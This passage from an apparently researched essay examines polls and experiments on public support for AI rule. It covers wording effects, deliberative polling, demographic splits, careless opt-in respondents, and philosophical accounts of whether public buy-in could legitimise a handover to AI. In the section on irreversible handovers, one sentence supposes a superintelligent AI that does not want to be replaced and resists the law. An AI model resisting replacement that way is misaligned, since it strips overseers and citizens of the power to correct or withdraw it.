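Battiston and colleagues also tested whether people would act on their views by inviting them to sign a real petition on Change.org. Almost 43% said they would sign, but only about 3% did. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered willingness to sign by about 3 points. Reading an argument can thus raise people's support for an AI policy without making them more likely to act on it.

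Longer and more alarming texts can have clear effects too. In a separate part of the experiment by Hou and colleagues, 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and afterwards had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Their views on losing control of AI did not clearly change. This part had no comparison group, and people who have just read warnings may guess which answer the researchers expect.

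Information about subjects other than catastrophe can also change people's answers. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative information about AI's environmental effects. Positive information lowered support for regulating AI and raised support for subsidising technology that uses it.

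One of the biggest shifts occurred at a public event at Harvard. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience's median estimate of the probability of existential risk from AI developed without restraint rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and a two-sided conversation. People who knew less about the subject shifted more. The audience had chosen to attend and was already very worried, so we can't tell from this result how the general public would react.

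For comparison, the next table ranks the effects on a common scale. It leaves out the Harvard event, which had no comparison group.

| What changed | Largest difference | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative to a ban on more powerful AI | 42 points | Uncertain |
| Alternative to a ban on local data centres | 19 points | Uncertain |
| Pessimistic or optimistic political statement | 9 points | Yes |
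| Frightening or hopeful frame | About 7 points | Yes |
| Mention of the technology leaders' fears | 4 points, possibly chance | Yes |
| Human-like language, or "AI" instead of "robots" | None detected | Yes |

In the true experiments, wording and arguments moved opinion by less than 10 points, so wording alone probably doesn't explain why support for advanced AI ranges from 6% in one survey to 41% in another. More plausible reasons are that the surveys proposed different things, asked different people and offered different alternatives. However, most of the experiments were about AI in general or its regulation. People have thought much less about AI lawmakers, so their answers on that subject may be easier to change.

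### Study and discussion

Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, gives people more than a few paragraphs of information. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes it, organisers first survey a random sample of citizens, who then read balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question experts with opposing views. The organisers then survey them again to measure how much their opinions have changed. Average opinion often changes substantially, and people on opposite sides of a complicated policy question can move closer together.

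A deliberative poll estimates what the public *would* think if everyone had time to study the subject. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) stresses that this public is hypothetical, and notes an objection from sociologists that someone still has to choose how to frame the questions. The organisers of a deliberative poll on superintelligent AI would have to decide, for example, whether to give equal time to experts who expect disaster and experts who dismiss the possibility.

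Discussions about AI have so far mostly been about how to govern it. vTaiwan, an online consultation project in Taiwan, recorded participants' opinions on five statements about AI governance before and after they talked. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that the discussion reduced polarisation. People in a group may agree more because they have learned from one another, or because they are reluctant to object.

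In another project, participants discussed how AI assistants should answer difficult questions. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) reports that the share who said the public has useful insights for guiding those answers was higher after each discussion than before it. In a later dialogue, support for a proposed policy also rose after people evaluated each of its clauses.

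These increases may reflect real learning, but people who have just spent time giving their opinions also have a reason to think such opinions are useful. In a deliberative poll on rule by AI, working through a hard question with other citizens could make participants more confident in human judgement, and so less willing to hand decisions to an AI system, whatever they had learned about AI. A fair test would need a comparison group that spent the same time discussing an unrelated topic.

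*Deliberative Polling* (qfrerichs, 2019) proposed a deliberative poll on artificial general intelligence because most people knew too little about it to have a settled view. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) cites a later experiment that used the method to study AI in the public sector. Organisers could therefore run a deliberative poll on AI lawmakers, though they would have fewer real cases to put in the reading material.

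### One proposal, written five ways

Suppose a pollster asks, "Would you support or oppose letting an AI system decide the national budget each year?" The table shows five ways to change this question. A split-sample experiment would ask one group the original question and five other groups a different changed version each.

| Change | Wording | Expected effect on support | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
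| Opening complaint | "Many people are unhappy with how politicians spend public money." | Small rise | Indirect |
| Promise of improvement | "If AI continues to improve..." | Small rise or none | Very little |
| Purpose | "...so that less money is wasted" | Small rise | Indirect |
| Named alternative | "...or should politicians decide, with advice from an AI system?" | Large fall | Good, but from other proposals |
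| Right of reversal | "Parliament could take this power back at any time." | Rise | Indirect |

The Heartland poll's questions combined a complaint, a promise of improvement and, in the question about the military, a purpose. Adding up the three expected effects wouldn't show how much they inflated support, because someone already persuaded by the complaint can't be persuaded again by the purpose.

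The closest evidence on the complaint about politicians comes from the YouGov experiment, which tested the technology leaders' fears about AI instead. Support for a pause was 4 points higher among people who read about those fears, a difference that could be due to chance. The complaint could have a larger effect on people who are already angry with their government, but no experiment here has tested that.

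Telling respondents to assume that AI will improve might change their answers very little. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents gave similar answers about jobs in 10 years and in 50, so people may also skip over a condition about future AI. Yet the condition matters a great deal to anyone who reads it carefully, because it asks about a much better AI than today's.

Stating a purpose is similar to the hopeful frame that Bingaman and colleagues tested in their experiment, which did not raise support significantly compared with no frame. Reducing waste is a more specific benefit than solving the world's problems, so it might be more persuasive. IE University's question about parliamentary seats also stated a purpose, but every respondent read it, so its effect is unknown.

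The alternative named in the question probably matters most. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, many voters stopped choosing a ban once they could choose standards instead. Similarly, many people who would accept an AI-written budget over the present system might prefer politicians who take advice from AI, if offered that choice. But support for the AI might rise if the only alternative were the current government in the middle of a corruption scandal.

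To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect, the pollster would need about 1,500 people in each of the six groups, or 9,000 in all. For a 10-point effect, about 2,300 in total would be enough.

The hardest effect to predict is that of telling respondents parliament could later end the arrangement. In the German experiment on the EU budget, approval by politicians removed most of the penalty for using AI, but approving each budget in advance is different from being able to end the arrangement later. Adding this power also changes the proposal itself, because parliament would keep control over the AI system even while the system decided the budget. Respondents who say yes only if parliament has this power support rule by AI on a trial basis, and a poll that didn't mention it would count them as opponents.

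## Who favours AI rule, and can the figures be trusted?

In most surveys that report results by age or gender, younger people and men are more open to rule by AI than older people and women. Less predictably, conservatives in the Heartland poll of likely US voters under 40 were about twice as likely as liberals to want an AI system to control most public policy, and Hispanic voters were much more in favour than white voters.

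### Differences within countries

The table adds together strong and moderate support for AI lawmaking in the detailed results from Rasmussen Reports.

| Characteristic | Support for AI controlling most policy |
|---|---|
| Sex | Men 46%, women 37% |
| Age | 18–24: 48%, 25–29: 53%, 30–34: 36%, 35–39: 27% |
| Ethnicity | White 33%, Black 49%, Hispanic 59% |
| Political views | Conservative 55%, moderate 45%, liberal 28% |
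| Party | Republican 46%, Democrat 42% |

With about 370 people in each age group, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is about 7 points. The fall after 30 is too large to be due to chance, but the rise from 48% to 53% could easily be. Rasmussen lists exactly 224 Black and 224 Hispanic respondents, each 15% of the sample. These look like weighted counts, so Rasmussen may have interviewed fewer people from these groups.

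The gap between conservatives and liberals was 27 points, but the gap between Republicans and Democrats was only 4, which is within the margin of error. That is odd, because most American conservatives are Republicans and most liberals are Democrats.

Pickering and colleagues found milder differences in Britain and Japan. They estimated how support varied with each characteristic while holding the others constant. In both countries, support for AI making decisions in place of politicians fell by about 0.01 points on the five-point scale with each year of age. A 70-year-old would score about 0.4 points lower than an otherwise similar 30-year-old.

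British women scored 0.17 points lower than men, and Japanese women 0.22 points lower. In Britain, the gap shrank to 0.06 points and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for how much people feared AI, expected benefits from it and felt able to use it. British women seem warier of AI in general, rather than especially opposed to its use in government. In Germany, König found a clear difference between the sexes on AI in public administration, and suggested women might fear for their jobs because more of them work in the public sector.

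Right-leaning Britons also supported AI decisions more than left-leaning ones did, which Pickering and colleagues had not expected. The effect was small, about 0.4 points between the two ends of the political scale, and they found no significant effect in Japan. This gives some precedent for the conservative enthusiasm in the Heartland poll, but not for a gap that large.

### Differences between countries

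Opinion varied most between countries in IE University's 2021 survey. About 75% of Chinese respondents favoured giving some parliamentary seats to an algorithm, while 69% of British respondents and 60% of Americans opposed it.

The Chinese figure is hard to compare with the others. Members of China's national legislature don't face competitive elections, so a Chinese respondent who gave some legislators' seats to an algorithm would lose less influence than a British one. In 2021, the British were the most sceptical of the eleven nationalities surveyed. But when IE University asked in 2019 about AI making important decisions, a third of British respondents preferred AI, one of the highest shares in Europe. A country's rank may therefore depend on what the pollster proposes.

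### Does distrust of politicians lead people to AI?

Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute told Rasmussen Reports that many people see institutions as so broken that putting AI in charge could hardly make things worse. The political scientist Robert Wyllie made a similar argument in The Washington Times. He said that young people are more pessimistic about technology than earlier generations were, so their support for AI government must reflect dissatisfaction with the people now in government.

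Young Americans are dissatisfied with the state of their country. Harvard IOP's *Survey of Young Americans’ Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2025) covered 2,040 people aged 18 to 29 in the week after the Heartland poll. Only 13% thought the country was heading in the right direction, and 64% called it a democracy in trouble or a failed democracy.

They didn't trust AI much either. Only 25% had at least a fair amount of trust in AI to give them medical advice. Yet about 50% of the under-30s in the Heartland poll would let AI control most public policy. Rasmussen surveyed likely voters and asked about a future, better AI, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but it would be strange if twice as many people trusted AI to control public policy as trusted it to give medical advice.

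A rough test using Rasmussen's data does not support the distrust explanation. In November 2025, when Donald Trump was president and his party controlled both houses of Congress, 57% of respondents who strongly approved of his performance supported AI lawmaking, compared with 24% of those who strongly disapproved. If unhappiness with the government drove support, the people who were happy with it should have been less keen on AI.

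This is close to the opposite of what one would expect. Kendal told The Washington Times that conservatives are more cynical about institutions and more open to radical reform. That could reconcile his explanation with the result, since a person can like Trump for attacking Congress and the federal agencies. But Rasmussen didn't ask respondents how much they trusted Congress or the agencies.

Pickering and colleagues did measure trust in government, on a seven-point scale, and found that people with more trust were more accepting of AI. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because in Britain people who trusted the government were more willing to let AI help members of parliament, but trust had no detectable link with willingness to let AI replace them. Trust was linked to support for both only in Japan, and even there the most trusting people would score only about 0.3 points higher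 on support for replacement than the least trusting ($6 \times 0.05$).

It makes sense that trust in politicians matters more when AI only advises them, because people who trust politicians have reason to trust them to use it well. When AI would replace politicians, trust could raise support, because trusting citizens may expect the government to choose a good system, or lower it, because distrustful citizens may be glad to see the politicians go. In Britain, these effects might roughly cancel out.

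König's finding that populists oppose AI in politics needs a similar qualification. Most definitions of populism include anger at a self-serving elite, but König deliberately left that out and measured only the belief that politics should carry out the people's true will as directly as possible. People who believe this have an obvious reason to dislike a system that works out the answer from data.

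König measured anger at politicians separately and found no clear link with support for replacing them with AI. Germans who were less satisfied with how democracy works were somewhat more supportive, and so were those with less trust in institutions when he tested trust without the other measures of discontent. These links are slight evidence for the distrust explanation in Germany, but they are far too weak to explain why some people want AI rule and most don't.

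Wording could explain part of the disagreement between these studies. Rasmussen reminded people that many Americans are unhappy with their politicians, and the Collective Intelligence Project asked whether AI could decide better than government representatives. Both questions let people express contempt for politicians by choosing AI, even if they don't think much of AI. König and Pickering et al. asked about uses of AI without criticising politicians first.

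Japan and Britain also discuss AI differently. Japan's Cabinet Office presents AI as a core technology in its plan for the country's future, so a Japanese person who trusts the government may also trust its enthusiasm for AI. British debate has focused more on ethics and oversight, and trusting the British government doesn't imply enthusiasm for AI.

### What the chatbot figures measure

The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives, which seems to support the distrust explanation. But according to the project's description of its questions, participants rated chatbots separately from other people and institutions, so the 58% is most likely the share who trust chatbots, not the share who trust them more than representatives.

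Even the simpler figure is uncertain. Agnew put trust in chatbots at 56.6%, and the report with the 58% also gives 55%. Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* gives 50%, based on three rounds with 3,076 participants in total. One of these was the round that produced the 58%, with 1,058 participants. If both figures are right, trust in the other two rounds must have averaged

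$$\frac{0.50 \times 3076 - 0.58 \times 1058}{3076 - 1058} = 0.46$$

or 46%. Either the 58% came from an unusually favourable round, or the project counted the answers in different ways.

Chatbots could also be more popular than politicians without anyone turning to them out of distrust. A person may trust a chatbot because it gives good advice on cooking and tax forms, and distrust politicians for unrelated reasons. To test the distrust explanation, researchers would have to check whether the participants who distrust their representatives are also the ones who think AI would decide better. The project publishes its data, so others could do this.

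The regional results don't show whether distrust of government drives support for AI decisions. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, participants in Asia have more trust in AI companies and less confidence in government, while the reverse is true in Europe. If distrust does drive support, those in Asia should be more likely than those in Europe to say that AI could decide better, but the project gives only a combined figure of 38% for that question.

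Its 2026 round is more informative. Asked what stopped them from having a say in community decisions, 48.7% of participants said their view wouldn't change anything, while only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them. Very few of the people who felt powerless, then, wanted to hand decisions over to AI.

### How careless answers inflate support

Some patterns in the Heartland poll could come from people who click through surveys for a reward without reading the questions. In February 2022, Pew asked people in an opt-in survey whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Hardly any Americans have one, but 12% of respondents under 30 said yes. So did 24% of those who said they were Hispanic, compared with 2% of everyone else.

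Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) suggests some of these people may have lied about their age or ethnicity to get past screening questions and collect the reward. Weighting can't correct for this, because the pollster treats someone who falsely claims to be 22 as a real 22-year-old.

Support in the Heartland poll was highest among these same groups, people under 30 and Hispanic voters. The poll also screened respondents, accepting only likely voters under 40. According to Rasmussen Reports' *Methodology*, the firm calls random telephone numbers with a recorded voice and uses an online panel to reach people without landlines. Few people under 40 have a landline, so most respondents probably came from the panel. Rasmussen selects panel members at random, but if they volunteered to join the panel, they are still an opt-in sample.

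Suppose that a share $c$ of respondents say yes to everything and that a share $t$ of the others really support a proposal. The survey will then show support of

$$s = c + (1 - c)\,t$$

If only 5% really supported AI rule, careless answers at the rates in Pew's submarine test would raise the figure to 16% among people under 30 and 28% among Hispanic respondents. The same equation can be turned round to estimate real support from a reported figure:

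$$t = \frac{s - c}{1 - c}$$

| Group in the Heartland poll | Reported support | Support after removing careless answers at Pew's rate | Careless share needed to explain the whole gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 50% | 43% | 32% (to match the 27% among ages 35–39) |
| Hispanic | 59% | 46% | 39% (to match the 33% among white voters) |

Correcting for careless answers at the rates Pew found would lower both figures but leave large gaps. Careless answers would have to be much more common than in the submarine test to explain the gaps completely.

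That is possible. In a December 2023 opt-in poll, 48% of adults under 30 said abortion should always be illegal or legal only in special circumstances. When Pew repeated the question on its probability panel, the figure was 23%. If careless answers alone caused the difference, at least 32% of the opt-in poll's young respondents must have been careless ($0.25/0.77$). Opposition to abortion is also fairly common, so a poll can be badly wrong about ordinary opinions as well as unlikely claims such as having a submarine licence.

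### Signs of carelessness in the Heartland poll

Some of Rasmussen's respondents gave answers that are hard to believe. Of those who said they had voted for Kamala Harris, 21% approved of Trump's performance, including 13% who strongly approved. Among self-described conservatives, 26% said they had voted for Harris.

Trump's approval was also suspiciously high, at about 48% among the poll's under-30s compared with 29% in the Harvard IOP survey. Carelessness may not explain the whole gap, because Harvard included people who don't vote and Rasmussen's polls have often been more favourable to Trump than other pollsters'.

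Strong support for AI lawmaking was also unusually common among people who chose the first answer listed for several unrelated questions.

| Question and first answer | Strong support among people who gave it | Strong support among people who gave other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's performance: strongly approve | 39% | 12–18% |
| Importance of religion: very important | 35% | 9–17% |
| Currently in higher education: yes | 35% | 15% |
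| Date through an app or website in the past year: yes | 33% | 14% |
| Political views: conservative | 30% | 15–19% |
| Living arrangements: alone | 24% | 14–32% |
| 2024 vote: Harris | 19% | 17–23% |

The last two rows don't fit the pattern, and some of the others may reflect real differences in opinion. Students are young, for example, and young people were more supportive. But only 13% of respondents with a college degree strongly supported AI lawmaking, so 35% of current students is surprisingly high. Someone who clicked the first answer every time would be recorded as a very conservative, very religious student who voted for Harris, strongly approves of Trump and wants AI to make the laws.

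Pew Research Center's earlier study, *Assessing the risks to online polls from bogus respondents* (2020), found something similar. Of the respondents Pew identified as bogus, 78% approved of Trump and 84% approved of Obamacare, the health care law he had tried to repeal. Some answered open questions with phrases like "Great product", as if the survey were about shopping.

People like this could create a link between approving of Trump and supporting AI rule where none exists. Suppose that 15% of respondents say yes to everything. Among the other 85%, suppose that 40% approve of Trump and 30% support AI lawmaking, with no connection between the two. Support for AI lawmaking among people who approve of Trump would then be

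$$\frac{0.15 + 0.85 \times 0.40 \times 0.30}{0.15 + 0.85 \times 0.40} = 0.51$$

or 51%, compared with 30% among everyone else. In the actual poll, it was 53% among those who approved of Trump and 30% among those who disapproved. Total support would be 41%, exactly as Rasmussen reported, although only 30% of the people who read the question would support the proposal.

The match is only limited evidence, because adjusting three numbers is usually enough to reproduce three results. But the example could also help explain why 21% of Harris voters in the poll approved of Trump. If half of the careless respondents claimed to have voted for Harris, they would make up about 17% of her voters in the poll, which would account for most of that 21%.

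Pew didn't study Rasmussen's respondents, so applying its findings to these subgroups is an inference. Young, conservative or Hispanic voters may really be more open to AI rule. The British and Japanese results make a real age difference more likely, although Pickering and colleagues also used online panels.

### Answers written by AI

People can also have an AI system fill in a survey for them. This would be harder to detect than careless answering, because a chatbot probably wouldn't claim to have a submarine licence, or report voting for Harris and strongly approving of Trump. The effect on the results is also harder to predict, because careless people push support up by saying yes, while a chatbot answering as a young conservative gives whatever answers its training data suggest for one. That could make groups look more alike or more different than they are.

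Some researchers produce AI answers deliberately. Agnew describes work at the Collective Intelligence Project on "digital twins", AI systems that simulate how particular people or groups would respond. The project uses its Global Dialogues to check how accurately language models predict the answers of different groups. This check works only if humans wrote the original answers. But the project pays participants to take part online, where they can easily use a chatbot, so a model could score well partly by predicting another model's answers.

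### How to check the Heartland result

The best check would be to ask a probability panel Rasmussen's exact question, as Pew did with the questions on abortion and the Holocaust. If about half of under-30s still supported AI lawmaking, careless answers could not be the main explanation.

Rasmussen could check the 41% figure using data it already has, by publishing the telephone and online results separately and recalculating support without the people who gave contradictory answers. A large drop in support would suggest that careless respondents had inflated the figure.

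A small drop would be less conclusive, because cleaning the data only partly fixes the problem. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three ways of removing bogus respondents from a November 2024 survey. Trap questions and an automated screening service improved the data somewhat, but matching respondents to official voter records did not reduce the errors.

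## Could public support make a handover of power to AI legitimate?

Surveys can measure whether people regard an arrangement as legitimate, but not whether it is. In the German experiment on the EU budget, people thought the process about as fair when politicians approved an AI system's proposal as when no AI was involved. If the politicians had signed the proposal without reading it, respondents would have been approving of a check that didn't exist. People can also make the opposite mistake, such as calling an honest election rigged because their side lost.

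An arrangement is legitimate in the moral sense if it gives someone the right to make decisions that bind everyone, including those who disagree. Public support might help give an AI system that right, but how much it helps depends on where the right to rule comes from.

### Good results or a fair process

Some philosophers think legitimacy comes entirely from results. On this view, as Danaher describes it in *The Threat of Algocracy*, political procedures are tools for achieving goals such as less crime or greater well-being, and the better they achieve them, the more legitimate they are. Danaher doubts that anyone holds the view in pure form, although the philosopher Richard Arneson has defended something very close. If it is right, public support matters only indirectly, for example because people obstruct a government they hate. An AI system that governed well would then hardly need a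 vote to be legitimate, and even a 90% vote could not legitimise one that governed badly.

Danaher objects that a court could then treat witnesses cruelly whenever cruelty produced more accurate verdicts. Someone who judges by results can reply that the witness's suffering is a bad result too. That reply answers the objection about cruelty, but it helps less with AI rule, because someone has to decide which results count and how much growth is worth a given amount of inequality before anyone can say that an AI system is governing well. People disagree about this, and they can't settle the disagreement by looking at the results.

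Procedural accounts start from that disagreement. On these accounts, a decision binds people because of how it was made, for instance because everyone affected could understand the issue and contribute. In the philosopher Thomas Christiano's version, a society openly treats its members as equals by giving each an equal vote when they can't agree.

On this view, a referendum alone would not legitimise rule by AI, because it would give people an equal say in only one decision. If the AI system then set taxes for thirty years without asking anyone, those decisions would lack the equal say that made the referendum binding.

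Critics of procedural accounts usually object that a fair process can still produce a terrible decision. Most proceduralists respond by adding limits, such as basic rights that no majority can remove. David Estlund also requires that democratic procedures tend to make better decisions than chance would. Danaher prefers a mixed account, in which legitimacy depends on both the process and the results.

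Estlund is better known for arguing that knowing more doesn't give someone the right to rule. His challenge to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even if political questions have better and worse answers, and some people are more likely to find the better ones, he denies that those people should therefore be in charge, because others could reasonably refuse to accept the supposed experts' authority.

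Even if a large majority trusted an AI system's judgement, that would not fully answer Estlund's objection, because his test is whether people *could* reasonably refuse, and a poll shows only how many do. But support of 95% would be some evidence that there wasn't much to object to, if people knew what they were supporting.

### Decisions that nobody can follow

Danaher applies Estlund's worry to computers. He uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind public decisions, and so limit how people can take part in them. An algocracy can arise without any AI seizing power. Danaher argues that legitimate procedures must let people participate in decisions and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by reducing both participation and understanding.

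Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each new item wherever there is shelf space. Unrelated products sit side by side, so workers need the algorithm to find anything. The system is efficient, and everyone understands roughly why the company uses it, but nobody could run the warehouse without it. Danaher fears that public decisions could come to depend on algorithms in the same way, one useful improvement at a time. A majority might support every improvement and still not want the resulting system.

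Danaher says that if the state is going to coerce people whom it regards as equals, they must be able to examine and challenge the factors behind its choices, though they needn't follow every line of code. One could object that people already obey rules they don't understand, since most taxpayers couldn't say how the authorities choose whom to audit. But Danaher doesn't think it is enough for them to know that an algorithm looks for likely tax evaders.

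Building more understandable systems would help, but Danaher sees three obstacles. Companies and governments keep many algorithms secret. Machine learning produces rules that even the programmers may not be able to explain. And many programs work together, so understanding one may not explain the result.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that opacity removes legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations owed to the public. If an algorithm wrongly accuses someone of tax evasion and they can't contest it, for example, the wrong would be the lack of an appeal. On this view, an AI system that nobody understood could be legitimate in principle, as long as people could appeal and get mistakes corrected. Danaher could reply that an appeal isn't worth much if no judge can tell whether the decision was mistaken. That seems right for complicated questions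 such as monetary policy, but less so for a tax bill, which an accountant can check without knowing how the algorithm calculated it.

Danaher doesn't want governments to dismantle these systems, because they can make better predictions than officials and may be fairer. He considers several ways of keeping people involved, from human review of algorithms to merging humans with machines. He doubts any one of them would be enough, though a combination might be.

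### People choose the goals, AI chooses the policies

Some philosophers are more optimistic. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, imagines a "magical decision box" that makes better policy than humans in certain areas. He argues that a society should first use politics to work out its basic moral values, and then adopt the policies that best serve them. If AI is better than humans at finding those policies, he thinks it should be allowed to do so.

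Sætra considers five objections to the proposal. Two are that people may need political activity to live well and that laws may lose legitimacy if people don't help make them. The others are that machines, which aren't moral beings, perhaps shouldn't decide about human lives, that nobody might understand their decisions, and that it might be unclear who is accountable for them. He concludes that none of these defeats the proposal, provided that humans choose society's direction and fundamental goals, keep control of the system and have a backup. He suggests that political participation might even revive, because citizens would argue about what kind of society they want and leave the technical work to AI.

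But goals and technical work are hard to separate. Suppose voters tell an AI system to reduce poverty and protect the countryside. Someone still has to decide whether to build 10,000 cheap homes on a stretch of farmland, and there the two goals conflict. Sætra accepts that technical questions are also political. He follows the philosopher Arne Næss in wanting people to judge technical choices by their own ultimate values.

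This reply is reasonable, but it makes the proposal less radical. AI is close to being an adviser if citizens review every choice that involves a conflict of values, and it decides most of those conflicts itself if they review only a few. On Mireille Hildebrandt's account of democracy, as König presents it, people also can't settle the goals once and hand them over, because they keep reinterpreting their values in response to the rules they live under. For example, many voters would find out how much they cared about the farmland only when work began to clear it.

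According to the University of Oslo, Sætra has since argued that democracy may need new and stronger defences if human involvement in politics matters to us. He also warns against careless talk of "democratic" AI. These views are compatible with his earlier argument, in which he assessed whether particular objections succeed and took no position on the value of democracy.

### What would "strong public buy-in" mean?

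In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on building superintelligent AI until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and also "strong public buy-in". The statement defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, and political opposites such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

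The two conditions are separate, so the public could refuse superintelligent AI even if scientists agreed it was safe. That gives people a say in what sort of world they live in, as well as protection from accidents. But the statement doesn't define buy-in. A definition would have to specify at least how large a majority is needed, who votes, what the voters know and how long the result lasts.

The institute's own poll gives some idea of what different thresholds would require. In it, 16% accepted developing superhuman AI through normal business processes or faster, and 34% would accept it once it was proven safe and controllable. If scientists agreed that it was safe and everyone in the second group then accepted it, support would be 50%. Adding the 16% with ambiguous views would bring it to 66%. Safety alone could therefore produce a bare majority, but a two-thirds requirement would be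 very hard to meet unless some of the 30% who said "never" changed their minds.

Turnout matters too. If 60% of eligible voters take part and 55% of them vote yes, only 33% of the electorate has agreed. Democracies accept this when choosing a government because voters get another election in a few years.

The institute hasn't been very careful about which public it means. Its co-founder Anthony Aguirre said that nobody developing these systems had been "asking humanity if this is OK", and that the institute had asked. But its survey covered only 2,000 American adults. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so even unanimous support among them would leave out most of humanity.

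A deliberative poll would be a better guide than an ordinary survey to what voters might conclude if they were well informed. Its authority would still be limited, because the few hundred citizens who take part can't consent on everyone else's behalf. One solution is to publish the results of the deliberation before a vote open to everyone.

A single vote also becomes less representative with time. Suppose that 55% vote yes, that people remain voters for 60 years on average, and that the electorate is spread evenly across those ages. Twenty years later, the original supporters would make up

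$$0.55 \times \left(1 - \frac{20}{60}\right) = 0.37$$

or 37% of the electorate, even if none of them had changed their minds. A third of voters would never have been asked. Some countries guard against hasty changes by voting twice. Sweden's parliament, for example, must normally pass a constitutional amendment once before a general election and once after it. A similar rule for superintelligent AI would at least filter out majorities that depended on one good month of news, though it would do nothing for people who were still children at the second vote.

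### A handover that later voters can't undo

Another vote is useful only if people can act on the result. In 1852, by the official count, about 97% of French voters approved turning the republic into an empire under Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte. The vote was far from free, but even a free vote would have been troubling because voters could not simply remove him at a later election. He stayed in power until France's defeat by Prussia in 1870. Germany's present constitution bars any amendment that would abolish democracy, however large the majority behind it, so no level of public support there could lawfully authorise a permanent handover of all public power.

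Someone who thinks a people should be free to choose any form of government might find this paternalistic, and could add that many ordinary decisions are irreversible too. A parliament that lets a species die out or floods a valley also deprives later generations of a choice. But those generations can still pass laws about everything else, including how to deal with the loss, whereas a permanent handover would leave them with no power to respond at all.

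A legal right to take power back wouldn't necessarily make a handover reversible. The workers in Danaher's warehouse could vote to abandon the algorithm, but they would be left with thousands of unsorted boxes. A tax authority that had lost its experts, as in Wuttke and colleagues' dependency scenario, would be in a similar position. And if the AI system were superintelligent and didn't want to be replaced, the law might not stop it.

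Sætra's requirement of a backup addresses the loss of skills. To meet it, a government would have to keep training officials in work that AI normally does, and perhaps let them run a ministry for a month each year to show that they still can. This would be expensive, and politicians would be tempted to cut it whenever the AI system did well. But without something like this, the public would gradually lose the ability to reverse the handover.

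There is also a case against waiting. If superintelligent AI could cure most diseases, a ten-year delay would lead to deaths that no later vote could reverse. On a view that counts only results, preventing those deaths could outweigh the loss of later choices. On a procedural view, the deaths are a reason, possibly a very strong one, for voters to consider, but they don't allow anyone to decide on the voters' behalf.

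### People abroad and people who vote no

If one country builds superintelligent AI and loses control of it, people everywhere could die. Suppose that Americans voted to accept a 1% risk of human extinction. With about 7.9 billion people living outside the United States, the expected number of foreign deaths would be

$$0.01 \times 7.9 \text{ billion} = 79 \text{ million}$$

The 1% is invented, and many people in AI research would put the risk much higher or much lower, but the example shows why a national majority is not enough. Countries often harm foreigners without asking them, such as by raising interest rates, but people don't ordinarily think a vote entitles a country to expose its neighbours to a serious risk of death.

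A worldwide referendum would give everyone a vote, but China and India together have more than a third of the world's people, and Chinese citizens can't campaign freely against their government's position. A treaty would be more practical, but it would give each government a say, including governments their citizens hadn't chosen. A treaty between only the main AI powers would leave out most of the people at risk.

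Within a country, the minority usually has to accept the result of a fair vote. That is easier to justify when the minority keeps its basic rights and has a chance of winning the next vote. After a permanent handover, it would have no such chance, and its rights would depend on the AI system. Opponents also couldn't opt out, because they can refuse a brain implant but couldn't avoid living alongside superintelligent AI.

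AI rule could nonetheless benefit some minorities. Danaher discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automated decisions protect weaker groups by giving officials less room to act on their prejudices. Zarsky suggests that some unease about automation comes from a privileged majority that expects human officials to favour it. Danaher doesn't endorse this, because programmers can build the same prejudices into a system. But if Zarsky is right, majority opposition to AI decisions is sometimes a poor guide to what is fair. His argument works better for decisions such as whom to search at an airport than for choosing a society's goals, because minorities need a say in those goals more than they need consistency.

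### Consent without understanding

In principle, voters could consent to AI rule in the same way that patients consent to operations they couldn't explain in any detail. The patients' consent is valid because the surgeon has told them what the operation is for, how often it goes wrong and what else they could do. Other doctors can check what the surgeon says.

But nobody can yet supply most of that information for superintelligent AI. Surgeons know the risks of an operation from thousands of earlier patients, but no superintelligence has been built yet. Bengio commented on the statement that scientists still have to work out how to design AI systems that can't harm people. This is one reason to require scientific consensus as well as public buy-in, as the statement does. If the public agrees before experts can estimate the risk, it is more like a patient who agrees to a new operation based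 on a good impression of the surgeon.

Where voters get their information also matters. Many would probably ask a chatbot about the proposal, and the company that made the chatbot might hope to build the AI system they were voting on, so even an honest answer would come from an interested party. A good process would give voters material from people with nothing to gain, although people who understand the technology and have no stake in it may be hard to find.

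König raises the related concern that people may accept unaccountable AI because it is convenient and efficient. This could gradually lead to a kind of paternalism that keeps the outward forms of democracy. Widespread contentment would then be a result of the handover, so it couldn't serve as permission for it.

### Does majority opposition make building it illegitimate?

If public support can't by itself make a handover legitimate, majority opposition may not make building superintelligent AI illegitimate. In the Bryson Gillette poll of registered voters, 58% opposed companies building it. But people in a free society are allowed to do many things that most of their neighbours dislike, such as publishing an offensive book. As Danaher uses the term, public decisions need legitimacy when they coerce people, and a company training an AI model isn't obviously coercing anyone.

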